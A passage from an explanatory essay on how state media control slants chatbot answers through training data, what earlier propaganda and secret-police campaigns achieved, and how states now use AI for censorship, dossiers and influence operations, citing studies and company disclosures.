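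After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. In one example, the original model's answer described China as an autocracy, while the answer from a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democracy.

Some of this effect came simply from training on more Chinese text, because general web pages also made answers more favourable, though less so than scripted news did. According to the companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

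A government could easily write 6,400 articles, but they might not sway a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that models respond more strongly to text they were trained on recently, so the same articles might have much less influence if they were scattered through an enormous training set.

The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models. If state media had influenced them, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese, the language of most of that material, than in English. The researchers asked the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges could compare them without knowing the original language. Nine human judges rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China, but their choices on other subjects were close to chance.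 AI judges found the same pattern in other models, including GPT-4o, at 84%. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked.

These audits show that changing the language changes the answer, but they cannot show that state media is the reason. A developer may train a model differently for Chinese users, or ordinary Chinese writers may describe their government more politely than foreigners do, partly because of censorship. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports a similar difficulty in separating the influence of training data from that of a developer's region and its rules on content.

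The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so that one government could plausibly influence most of what people write in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models' answers in the local language were to its government, compared with their answers in English. This correlation may not be due to media control, because countries with censored media differ from others in many other ways, and some of their languages have little text online, which could also affect the answers.

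Together, the studies are convincing evidence that control of the press influences chatbots through their training data. Each covers a gap in the others, but none traces the whole path from a censored newspaper to a commercial model's answer. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had deliberately influenced chatbots this way.

### Newer models give similar answers

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had largely retired the models it tested by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, the companion page on the Chinese and English comparison, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Good Authority reports that GPT-5.5 also reproduced the international pattern, this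 time across 38 countries.

The new tests differ from the old ones, so exact comparisons are unsafe. The researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The judges were also AI models, and some were among the models being judged. The newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, but *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers had given them different instructions.

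Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were strongly favourable to China's government in both Chinese and English, with only a small gap between the two. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese law requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model may therefore be slanted by design as well as by its training data.

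The international result is the most worrying one for Irena. Suppose nearly everyone who speaks her language lives in her country, and the ministry controls the newspapers. If she distrusts the ministry's chatbot and asks an American one about the hospital instead, most of that chatbot's training data about her country may come from those same newspapers. If she speaks English, she could try asking in English.

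None of the six studies tested whether the answer would change her mind. Other experiments show that chatbots can shift people's opinions in conversation, but those chatbots argued openly and were meant to persuade. A slightly flattering description of a government might have much less effect, though people might also resist it less.

### What an owner could do on purpose

None of these experiments shows what would happen if an owner slanted a feed or chatbot for everybody for years, but they suggest it would have some effect. X's algorithm increased the share of conservative posts by only 2.5 percentage points, yet the opinions of people new to it shifted within seven weeks.

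A shift of that size affects many people if the platform is large. In a hypothetical country of 16.4 million people where a quarter use the feed, a new slant that changed 5% of users' views on an issue would affect 205,000 people. The owner would pay almost nothing to reach them. But they would have changed their view on one issue, not necessarily their vote, and nobody has shown that a second slant would change the views of another 205,000.

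A more heavily tilted feed might shift opinion more, or the effect might soon level off. People who already oppose the owner's position may ignore the posts, as Democrats on X apparently did, and may leave if the feed becomes too one-sided. The American users in these experiments also had plenty of other news. In a country where every other outlet repeats the government's line, people would hear less that contradicts a tilted feed, but the feed would also add less to what they already hear.

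Experiments on individuals may underestimate a platform owner's power to shift opinion, because everyone around the participants keeps the ordinary feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that an algorithm can also change what people write, since it rewards some kinds of posts. If a platform buries posts about a march, for example, the organisers may stop writing them.

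If opinions persist because people keep following accounts the algorithm showed them, a platform's owner could have a lasting effect by promoting friendly accounts for a few months, then returning to neutral ranking before anybody investigated. A rule that lets users switch off the algorithm would come too late for people who had already followed those accounts.

Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a feed, since anyone can ask it the same question in two languages and compare the answers. To find out what a feed leaves out for one user, researchers need the platform's data or permission to install a program on that user's computer. A chatbot that remembered users and tailored its answers to them would be just as hard to check.

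## What propaganda and secret police achieved in earlier states

Several twentieth-century governments controlled what people heard and read for years, while experiments on social media feeds and chatbots last a few weeks. The governments' own accounts of how well this control worked are poor evidence. When Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, declared in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio, he was praising his own work.

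To find out what propaganda changed, researchers need to compare people who received it with otherwise similar people who missed it. Such comparisons are sometimes possible by accident, as when a hill blocks a radio signal or a new textbook reaches one province a year before another.

### German radio changes sides

Until 1929, German radio stations mostly avoided politics and aired concerts, lectures, sport and weather reports. The government then added pro-government political news and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the stations, and he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

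*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares calculated radio reception with voting in 958 districts. Reception was better near big cities, which differed from the countryside in many other ways. The paper adjusts for such differences, but its best evidence is the timing. In 1928, when the stations avoided politics, reception made no difference to the Nazi vote. In 1930, when they carried the government's news, the Nazis gained less ground where reception was good. In March 1933, when the broadcasts favoured them, they gained more ground there. A hidden difference between districts could explain this only if its effect happened to reverse at the same time as the broadcasts' political slant.

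Researchers estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. By this estimate, radio accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933. During the March campaign, the Nazis also arrested communist leaders and attacked their rivals' meetings. Because they did this across the country, comparing districts should remove most of its effect from the estimate, though the broadcasts may have worked better because opponents could not answer them.

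Adena and colleagues also estimated what share of listeners changed their vote because of the radio. The government's message against extremist parties persuaded 36.8% of listeners in 1930, and the Nazis' message persuaded 9.8% in 1933. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each registered radio. The Nazi figure may be lower because the campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and because it is easier to put voters off a party than to win them over to one.

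### Hitler's speeches

Hitler's rallies seem to have won far fewer votes than their reputation suggests. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) traced 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler chose populous places, where his party tended to do worse, so simply comparing visited and unvisited areas would mislead. The study therefore matched each visited area with an unvisited one that he had been about equally likely to visit, based on factors such as the number of voters and the distance to the nearest airfield, and compared how much the vote had changed in each since the previous election. It left out places close to the visited areas to avoid counting people who had travelled to a speech.

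Most of the effects of Hitler's campaign visits on the Nazi vote were close to zero, although the party's national share rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932. The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election, which Hitler lost but in which his visits appear to have won him votes. President Hindenburg limited that campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances.

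By contrast, his visits before the 1930 election lowered turnout by 2.4 percentage points without changing the Nazi vote, and the communists seem to have lost most from this. Selb and Munzert link the drop to evidence that the Nazis used violence around their rallies to intimidate opponents.

This method cannot detect an effect that newspapers had equally across Germany. The researchers think any such effect was small, because the Nazis' national newspaper had a low circulation and most of the press was local. Rallies also attract many people who already support the speaker, whereas a family that turns on the radio for a concert may hear a speech it did not choose.

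### Propaganda that backfired

Elections after March 1933 reveal little about what Germans thought, so Adena and colleagues counted letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic Nazi newspaper, and deportations of Jews up to 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, led to 22% more letters and 21% more deportations.

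This average combines opposite effects in two groups of cities. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns attacked their Jewish neighbours. In cities with a history of such attacks, Nazi radio had about three times its average effect. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no attacks, the same increase in signal led to 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

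Radio also had a larger effect where a far-right party had done well in 1924, which supports the result without assuming that attitudes survived for six centuries. The researchers suggest that listeners who recognised the broadcasts as lies thought worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. The drop in denunciations also suggests that the broadcasts changed minds, because merely assuring antisemites that nobody would punish them should not have reduced denunciations anywhere.

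### What children learned at school

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects that outlived the regime. They used 1996 and 2006 surveys of 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave strongly hostile answers to three questions, including one on whether Jews had too much influence in the world. The share was 3.6% among people born in other decades and 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, who were no older than 15 when the war ended.

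Voigtländer and Voth think schools and the Hitler Youth, the party's compulsory youth organisation, were mainly responsible for this. Teachers brought racial ideology into every subject, and it took up 45 of the 105 pages in the official Hitler Youth handbook. But the case for schools rests partly on ruling out other influences. Every school taught the same message, so the researchers could not compare children who were taught it with children who were not. They could compare towns with more and fewer radios, cinema seats and party members, and none of these predicted the children's later views. This does not contradict the radio study, which measured what people did under the regime, mostly as adults.

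Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which may have affected them too, but these experiences would not easily explain why local history mattered so much. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that if antisemitic parties had won ten percentage points more of the vote in one town than in another between 1890 and 1912, people born in the 1930s would be about 4.4 points more likely to be committed antisemites in the first town. For everyone else, the difference would be only 0.4 points.

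China provides a comparison between schools that is missing for Nazi Germany. Its provinces adopted a new high school politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Within a province, the last students to use the old textbooks were only a year ahead of the first to use the new ones. Students from provinces that switched in other years showed how much those two year groups would have differed without the new curriculum.

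Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, were more likely to consider China democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government wanted. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. Some may have repeated the answers they had learned for an exam without believing them.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority within about a hundred days. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station founded by Hutu extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

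*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes about 51,000 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM, a radio station that called for the killing. Rwanda's hills can block a radio signal in one village but not the next, so Yanagizawa-Drott compared RTLM's reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so better reception alone does not explain the result.

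RTLM drew about 6,000 militia members into the violence in places that could hear it, and 16,000 more as its effect spread to neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott links this spread to interviews suggesting that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

Danning (2018) criticises this estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, arguing that reception is a poor measure of listening. People in the region took radios to the fields and listened in bars or at neighbours' houses. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, whereas by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested how well the statistical model could tell which of two villages had more perpetrators. It was correct 64.4% of the time with the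 radio data and 64.5% without.

Neither objection is decisive. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one. Danning suspects that the errors were not random, because terrain affected both the estimates of reception and where families settled, but he does not show that this produced the result. And a factor that caused a tenth of the participation could still make little difference to a model that predicts little better than chance.

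In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus compared where and when the killing began in Rwanda with where people could probably hear the radio station RTLM. Violence started early in some of the most mountainous areas, where reception should have been poor. The international court that convicted the station's founders listed only about ten cases in which RTLM named people or places and attacks followed. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect but was not the main cause of the violence. The same argument appears in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

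Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators, and most said that local people had mobilised them. This need not conflict with an effect of 10%, because someone recruited by a neighbour might not have known that the neighbour had been listening to RTLM.

### Western television in East Germany

Most East Germans could watch West German television, which their government did not control. The main exception was the area around Dresden, which was in a valley and too far from the transmitters. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used a survey of young East Germans from the late 1980s to compare the Dresden district with others. They found that Western television made viewers more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. People in areas without reception also applied more often for permission to leave the country.

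Kern and Hainmueller argue that viewers mainly wanted entertainment. American serials made life in a dull country easier to bear, while the freely available news programmes did not turn viewers against the state. Dresden may have differed from other districts in ways the researchers could not measure, and people in a dictatorship do not answer surveys entirely freely. Still, the result is consistent with a study by Crabtree and colleagues (2015), cited by Danning, that found no link between access to West German television and protests against the regime.

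### When propaganda had large effects

None of these campaigns converted a whole population. The larger effects had some conditions in common.

The success of propaganda depended partly on control of the channel. Both the Weimar government and the Nazis used radio while keeping their opponents off it, and Hitler's speeches won votes only when his main rival did not campaign. But a rival channel does not necessarily weaken a government, because it has to carry an opposing message that people want to hear. Most East Germans who watched West German television preferred its serials to its political programmes.

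Age also seems to matter. Children have few political opinions for a teacher to overcome, but they also have to attend lessons every day for years, and these studies cannot show how much each advantage contributes. An AI tutor that a ministry provides to every school would have both advantages, while a chatbot that Irena consults about the hospital once a month would have neither.

Nazi radio propaganda also worked best on people already inclined to believe it, and it reduced support for the Nazis in towns without a tradition of antisemitism. That counts against Amodei's prediction of mass brainwashing. However, a radio station cannot choose its listeners, while a ministry with profiles of its citizens could send a hostile message only to those likely to welcome it, and send the others something else or nothing. Personal data might help propagandists avoid a backlash even if it barely improves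 the wording of their messages.

Finally, listeners had reason to think that the broadcasts were backed by force. Nazi broadcasts in 1933 accompanied arrests and beatings. RTLM's listeners learned that they could kill Tutsi neighbours and take their property without punishment, and armed militias were recruiting in the same villages. It is hard to say how much of the effect was persuasion, because people may join in out of fear or greed without believing the propaganda.

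These conditions often occurred together, and a handful of regimes is too few to show which mattered most. Modest effects could still have terrible results, since a tenth of the perpetrators in Rwanda is 51,000 people.

### How the Stasi used informers

East Germany's Stasi relied heavily on informers. An officer who wanted to know about a church group, for example, looked for someone who already belonged to it or could join without arousing suspicion. He studied that person's background before approaching them. Recruits usually signed a pledge of secrecy and chose a code name, then met the officer regularly, often in a borrowed flat. The officer compared their reports with those of other informers, who did not know about one another, and decided whether to open a case.

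Most Stasi informers seem to have cooperated out of political conviction or for some advantage, and blackmail was less common than it is in films. Many people refused. One simple way to do so was to tell friends that the Stasi had approached them, because an informer is useless once everybody knows about them. This supports part of the argument that automated monitoring would remove a restraint, since software cannot refuse to inform. But the Stasi found enough willing people to cover the country densely.

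### Zersetzung

From the 1970s, the East German government wanted trade and recognition from the West, and political trials damaged its image. So the Stasi turned increasingly to *Zersetzung* ("decomposition" or "corrosion"). It aimed to disrupt opponents' lives so thoroughly that they had no time, friends or confidence left for politics, and to keep them from proving who was responsible.

Under a Stasi directive of January 1976, officers used informers and intercepted mail to find a target's weak points, such as an unhappy marriage or ambitions at work, and then drew up a plan for that person. The directive recommended mixing true and discrediting facts with false but believable ones, arranging failures at work, and sowing distrust within groups through anonymous letters, compromising photographs and rumours. Officers watched how the target reacted and adjusted the plan. The Stasi harassed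 the writer Jürgen Fuchs even after he moved to West Berlin, using night-time telephone calls and deliveries he had not ordered.

Zersetzung is the closest precedent for the loop that Chollet described. An important difference is that the Stasi usually did not need to change its targets' opinions, because a dissident who suspects all her friends can't organise anything, whatever she believes.

Each case took officers and informers months of work, so the Stasi could use the method only on selected people. Much of that work was reading private messages and writing letters in someone else's voice, which a language model can do cheaply. If Irena's ministry wanted to break up the group chat about the march, it could use a model to forge a message for each member that played on a grievance from the chat.

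It is hard to measure how well Zersetzung worked. Victims have described depression, broken marriages and lost careers. Officers claimed successes in the Stasi files, but they had an interest in doing so. Some of the groups and couples that split up might also have done so without police interference.

### What surveillance did to trust and income

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch measured the lasting damage that Stasi informers did to ordinary people. They could not just compare places with many informers to places with few, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or poor.

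Each East German district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited far more informers than others. The number of informers per inhabitant could therefore jump at a district border, although people on both sides lived in much the same conditions. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties across these borders, using surveys and economic data from after German reunification in 1990.

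Years after the Stasi was dissolved, people in counties that had had more informers trusted strangers and political institutions less. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. The loss of trust may have lowered incomes because people who had learned that any colleague might be an informer had good reason not to go into business with people they barely knew.

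The comparison is valid only if places on either side of a district border were similar in other important ways. A district office that recruited more informers may also have harassed or arrested more people, so the estimates may include the effects of punishment as well as surveillance. The results also don't show what unseen monitoring by software would do. East Germans distrusted one another because the informer was a person, perhaps a friend, whereas people whose messages are read by software may blame the state and still trust their neighbours.

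### The US Army watches American protesters

Democracies have also watched their own citizens on a large scale. After riots in American cities in 1967, the US Army expanded a domestic intelligence programme, officially to predict where it might have to send troops. It then collected information about civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War, nearly all of whom were acting lawfully. About 1,500 plain-clothes agents attended meetings and marches, sometimes posing as students or journalists. The Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

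This operation was small relative to the population. The United States had about one such agent for every 135,000 inhabitants, while the Stasi had about 750 times as many full-time staff per inhabitant. The agents evidently didn't frighten the anti-war movement into silence, since hundreds of thousands of people marched in Washington in November 1969. There is no good estimate of how many others stayed away, partly because few people knew about the programme while it was growing.

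The Army's programme came to light because Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, objected to it. He described it in a magazine article in January 1970, then persuaded more than a hundred former agents to tell what they knew. Senate hearings followed, and the Army cut the programme back. This is good evidence for Carlini's worry about replacing clerks and agents with software. However, exposing and curbing the programme also depended on a free press and an elected legislature, which East Germany did not have.

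### Why the Stasi could not prevent 1989

East Germany's government collapsed in the autumn of 1989, when the Stasi was larger than ever. The Stasi had plenty of information about the opposition. In a June 1989 report, it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members and identified 60 people as the hard core. Its informers worked inside these groups, and some of them later helped lead new political parties.

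On 31 August 1989, Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, asked his district chiefs whether an uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. One of them assured him that it was not, since the Stasi was there to prevent it. Less than six weeks later, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Most had never belonged to an opposition group, so a list of 2,500 activists was of little use in predicting the march.

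Historians such as Charles Maier and Jens Gieseke give most weight to causes of East Germany's collapse that more surveillance would not have removed. The economy was failing and the state was deep in foreign debt. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, which showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy. The Stasi had reported the public's discontent, but the ageing party leadership did little about it. Above all, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not use Soviet troops to save the government.

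A comparison with 1953 supports this last point. The Stasi was then small and failed to foresee that year's uprising, but Soviet tanks crushed it and the East German government survived. In 1989 the Stasi was far larger, but the Soviet tanks stayed in their barracks, and the government fell. In Leipzig, local officials could not get a clear order from Berlin and held the police back. China's government had sent its army against protesters in Beijing that June, and it remained in power.

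The Stasi knew a great deal about its declared opponents and still could not save the state, which weakens the claim that earlier secret police were held back by a shortage of people to read what they collected. The surveillance may still have kept the opposition small. After forty years of it, the organised opposition had only about 2,500 active members, and nobody knows how many it would have had without informers.

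The Stasi knew too little about ordinary people who belonged to no group, and a language model might have filled that gap. If the Stasi had used one to analyse everyone's letters in the summer of 1989, the Stasi might have learned how many people were losing their fear. Mielke and the party leaders would still have had to believe the report and then decide whether to shoot at demonstrators.

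## How states use AI for censorship, propaganda and policing today

Governments now use AI for parts of the work that the Stasi gave to informers, letter readers and case officers. Censorship in China is the best-documented example, because Chinese companies advertise censorship software and jobs. Police and intelligence services publish far less, so much of what outsiders know about their use of AI comes from leaked documents or from AI companies that found these services among their customers.

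### The informer

The Stasi needed informers to hear what people said in private and case officers to turn their reports into files. AI can now do much of the case officer's writing. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that suspected Chinese state-linked operators had used its Claude models to compile dossiers between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators' targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exile groups and organisers of Tiananmen Square commemorations. The operators collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings, and had Claude write daily situation reports.

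Most of this material seems to have come from websites and social media. An informer in the same church could also have reported what the minister said after the service. To learn that without an informer, a state needs access to people's phones. Russia has some of this access. *AI in an iron grip*, an article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, describes how the state interception system SORM records calls and text messages, and how software now transcribes the calls. A government with such a system can learn what Irena says by phone without an informer, but it still needs one to learn what she says in the school kitchen with her phone switched off.

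The disclosures don't show whether the dossiers helped anyone recruit a source or stop a protest. In Russia, the FSB, the domestic security service, commissioned a system called "Spider" to monitor the media, identify opposition figures and forecast unrest, but The Insider reports that the contractor could not make it work with the FSB's closed network. Duty officers still write the daily summaries, with help from older collection tools.

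Renting a foreign model also lets the supplier see what the police are doing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports, and from these OpenAI learned of a much wider effort against critics at home and abroad. The effort evidently still needed many staff despite using AI. OpenAI called it "resource-intensive", and The Insider puts the network at hundreds of employees and thousands of bots.

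### The censor

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts measured Chinese censorship before LLMs existed. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 websites soon after publication and later checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13%, most of them within a day. Posts that criticised the government were no more likely to be removed than posts that praised it. Censors targeted posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, whichever side the writer took.

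Websites enforced the rules with lists of banned words and employees who read whatever the lists flagged. Users evaded the lists with posts that only a person could then interpret, such as upside-down images of text or the phrase "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship.

AI models now do most of the first reading. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describe two products that the search company Baidu sells for this purpose. Together they work in four steps:

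1. A model screens each post, image or video and estimates the probability that it breaks a rule.
2. Depending on that probability, the program blocks the item, limits its spread or puts it in a queue.
3. Human reviewers decide the doubtful cases, such as satire and coded language.
4. Their decisions go back into training the model.

Chinese law makes every platform responsible for what its users post, so smaller companies have to censor too. Baidu and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sell them the tools to do it. Even small forums that could never have afforded a censorship department can now pay for this service.

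Ryan and colleagues also examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Most offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a Chinese city. Employers asked for "political acumen" and expected reviewers to report the model's mistakes so that engineers could correct them.

Even at these wages, a person costs far more than a model. At 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, a person would read 36 million words a year, or 48 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read the same amount for $48, about a hundredth of the lowest salary in that range. A company therefore has good reason to keep people only for cases the model gets wrong.

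It is unclear how many people still work in censorship. The Insider reports that AI has removed the need for large numbers of moderators, while Ryan and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 recruitment firms supplying censorship staff in 2025. Both could be true, because job advertisements show that companies still hire reviewers but don't show whether they hire fewer than before. The advertisements also predate 2026 models, which probably handle satire better.

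Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for a language model on how to classify and rank sensitive content. The dataset is evidence that someone was building such a system, but it doesn't show that the state was using it, because nobody has publicly identified the dataset's makers.

### How well the new censorship works

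China's internet regulator reported 5.61 million items removed and 49,000 accounts penalised in a campaign against the misuse of AI (People's Daily Online, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). The campaign covers fake news, impersonation and violent content as well as any political content, and the count of removals doesn't measure how much the censors missed. The descriptions of Baidu's and Tencent's systems come largely from the companies, which want to sell the systems. A better test would be to repeat King, Pan and Roberts's study and check whether posts about protests now disappear in minutes instead of hours.

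Chinese chatbots are easier for outsiders to test. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) asked five of them 80 sensitive questions in March 2025, using English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They recorded the traffic between the service and the user's computer to see what happened before an error message appeared. The services used filters that were separate from the model and could act on the user's question, the web search or the finished answer.

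Four of the five services blocked the same questions almost every time, but all five blocked answers much less consistently. Sometimes nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer before the service replaced it. Ablove and colleagues conclude that the companies still relied on old-fashioned blocking, placing a cruder program in front of the model, because training a model to refuse is not reliable enough to satisfy the law.

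Censorship is also weaker in languages with little online text. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models handled Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor them well, and that the Chinese state was paying for models that could. In tests reported in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), models still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request, which suggests that their filters work badly in those languages. For now, the languages of the people China watches most closely may be among the hardest for its AI to monitor, though police may have better models than the public does.

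### Students who did not look

Censorship can work despite gaps if few people look for them. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

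Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students with free access to read foreign news by giving them quizzes for four months, with small rewards they could win using answers from sites such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They also learned more about politics, became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and were more willing to pay for access.

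The first result supports Roberts's account of friction and goes further, since the students ignored the news even after the economists had removed most of the obstacles. The second shows how easily that indifference can end. A few months of quizzes were enough, and a friend's recommendation or a closed hospital might do the same. However, students at good universities may be easier to interest in foreign news than most people, and the experiment measured what they believed and planned, not whether they protested.

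### The broadcaster at home

Chinese officials were writing propaganda posts on a huge scale long before AI could do it for them. In a second study, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts estimated the total at 448 million a year. They extrapolated from leaked emails in which the propaganda office of a single district had collected nearly 44,000 posts, so the national figure could be well off. Most of the writers were government employees. They seldom argued with critics. They praised the country or changed the subject, often in bursts when unrest seemed likely.

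At 100 words each, all 448 million posts could be written for about $60,000 by a model that costs $1 per million tokens. But nobody has measured how well such posts distract people.

A more important change is that recommendation feeds now do part of the work of state broadcasting. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies and national achievements. Ryan and colleagues describe how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, screens videos before recommending them and can rank politically risky ones lower. A television station had to show everyone the same bulletin, but Douyin can place the approved message among cooking videos for Irena and football for her neighbour, so neither has to sit through the news to receive it. This evidence covers what the law requires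 and what the company reports doing. Experiments on American feeds are still the best guide to the likely effect on opinion.

### The broadcaster abroad

States have less control over channels in other countries, so their campaigns there are a harder test of AI propaganda. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet and had mostly copied articles from other publishers. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. Its daily output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. Dolan described its articles as no less credible or persuasive after it adopted AI.

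Matching the earlier articles was harder than it sounds, because professional journalists wrote many of them. But the finding is still only about producing articles. The Americans who judged the articles in a survey experiment read what the researchers gave them, and the experiment could not show how many people found the site on their own or changed their minds.

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University made public documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents describe a system that gathers social media data, builds profiles of individuals, and creates artificial personas that write to suit each target and adapt to the response, which is close to Chollet's loop. GoLaxy had compiled files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other Americans, and the documents also refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan. The researchers found no sign that the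 company had run a campaign in the United States, and GoLaxy denied the account of its work. The documents are internal plans and sales material, so they may reflect the company's aims or its pitch to clients rather than what the system can do, and they contain no independent measure of whether anyone was persuaded.

OpenAI's account of two campaigns in October 2026 gives more detail about reach. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. OpenAI did not report how many of those followers read an article. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in batches, and these drew few likes, views or replies.

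The Russian campaign operated in Latin America and was directed mainly against Ukraine. Its operators set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently had no idea whom they were working for and wrote most of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials denied them.

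In the operation that OpenAI considered the widest-reaching it had seen so far, the Russians posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a local outlet reported one such event. A Polish report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entry. The operation had real influence, but one politician's reaction is a modest result for the widest-reaching case OpenAI had seen.

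Both campaigns support the sceptics' argument about exposure. Articles in established outlets spread further than posts from fake accounts, and publication required a plausible person or institution. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for OpenAI, made the same point two years earlier, when he told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but does not solve the problem of distribution. AI may have helped a little with distribution since then. Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English good enough for editors at those outlets.

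The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and in some reports they took credit for events they had not caused. Stasi officers had the same incentive to exaggerate. AI makes false success reports easier to write, so a government that pays for propaganda may know less than before about the propaganda's effect.

OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and it has an interest in reporting campaigns it has stopped. Its reports would not include a group that runs a small model on its own computers, as Olejnik did. The most careful operations are therefore probably missing from the evidence, and some of them may have worked better than the ones OpenAI reported.

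### The police

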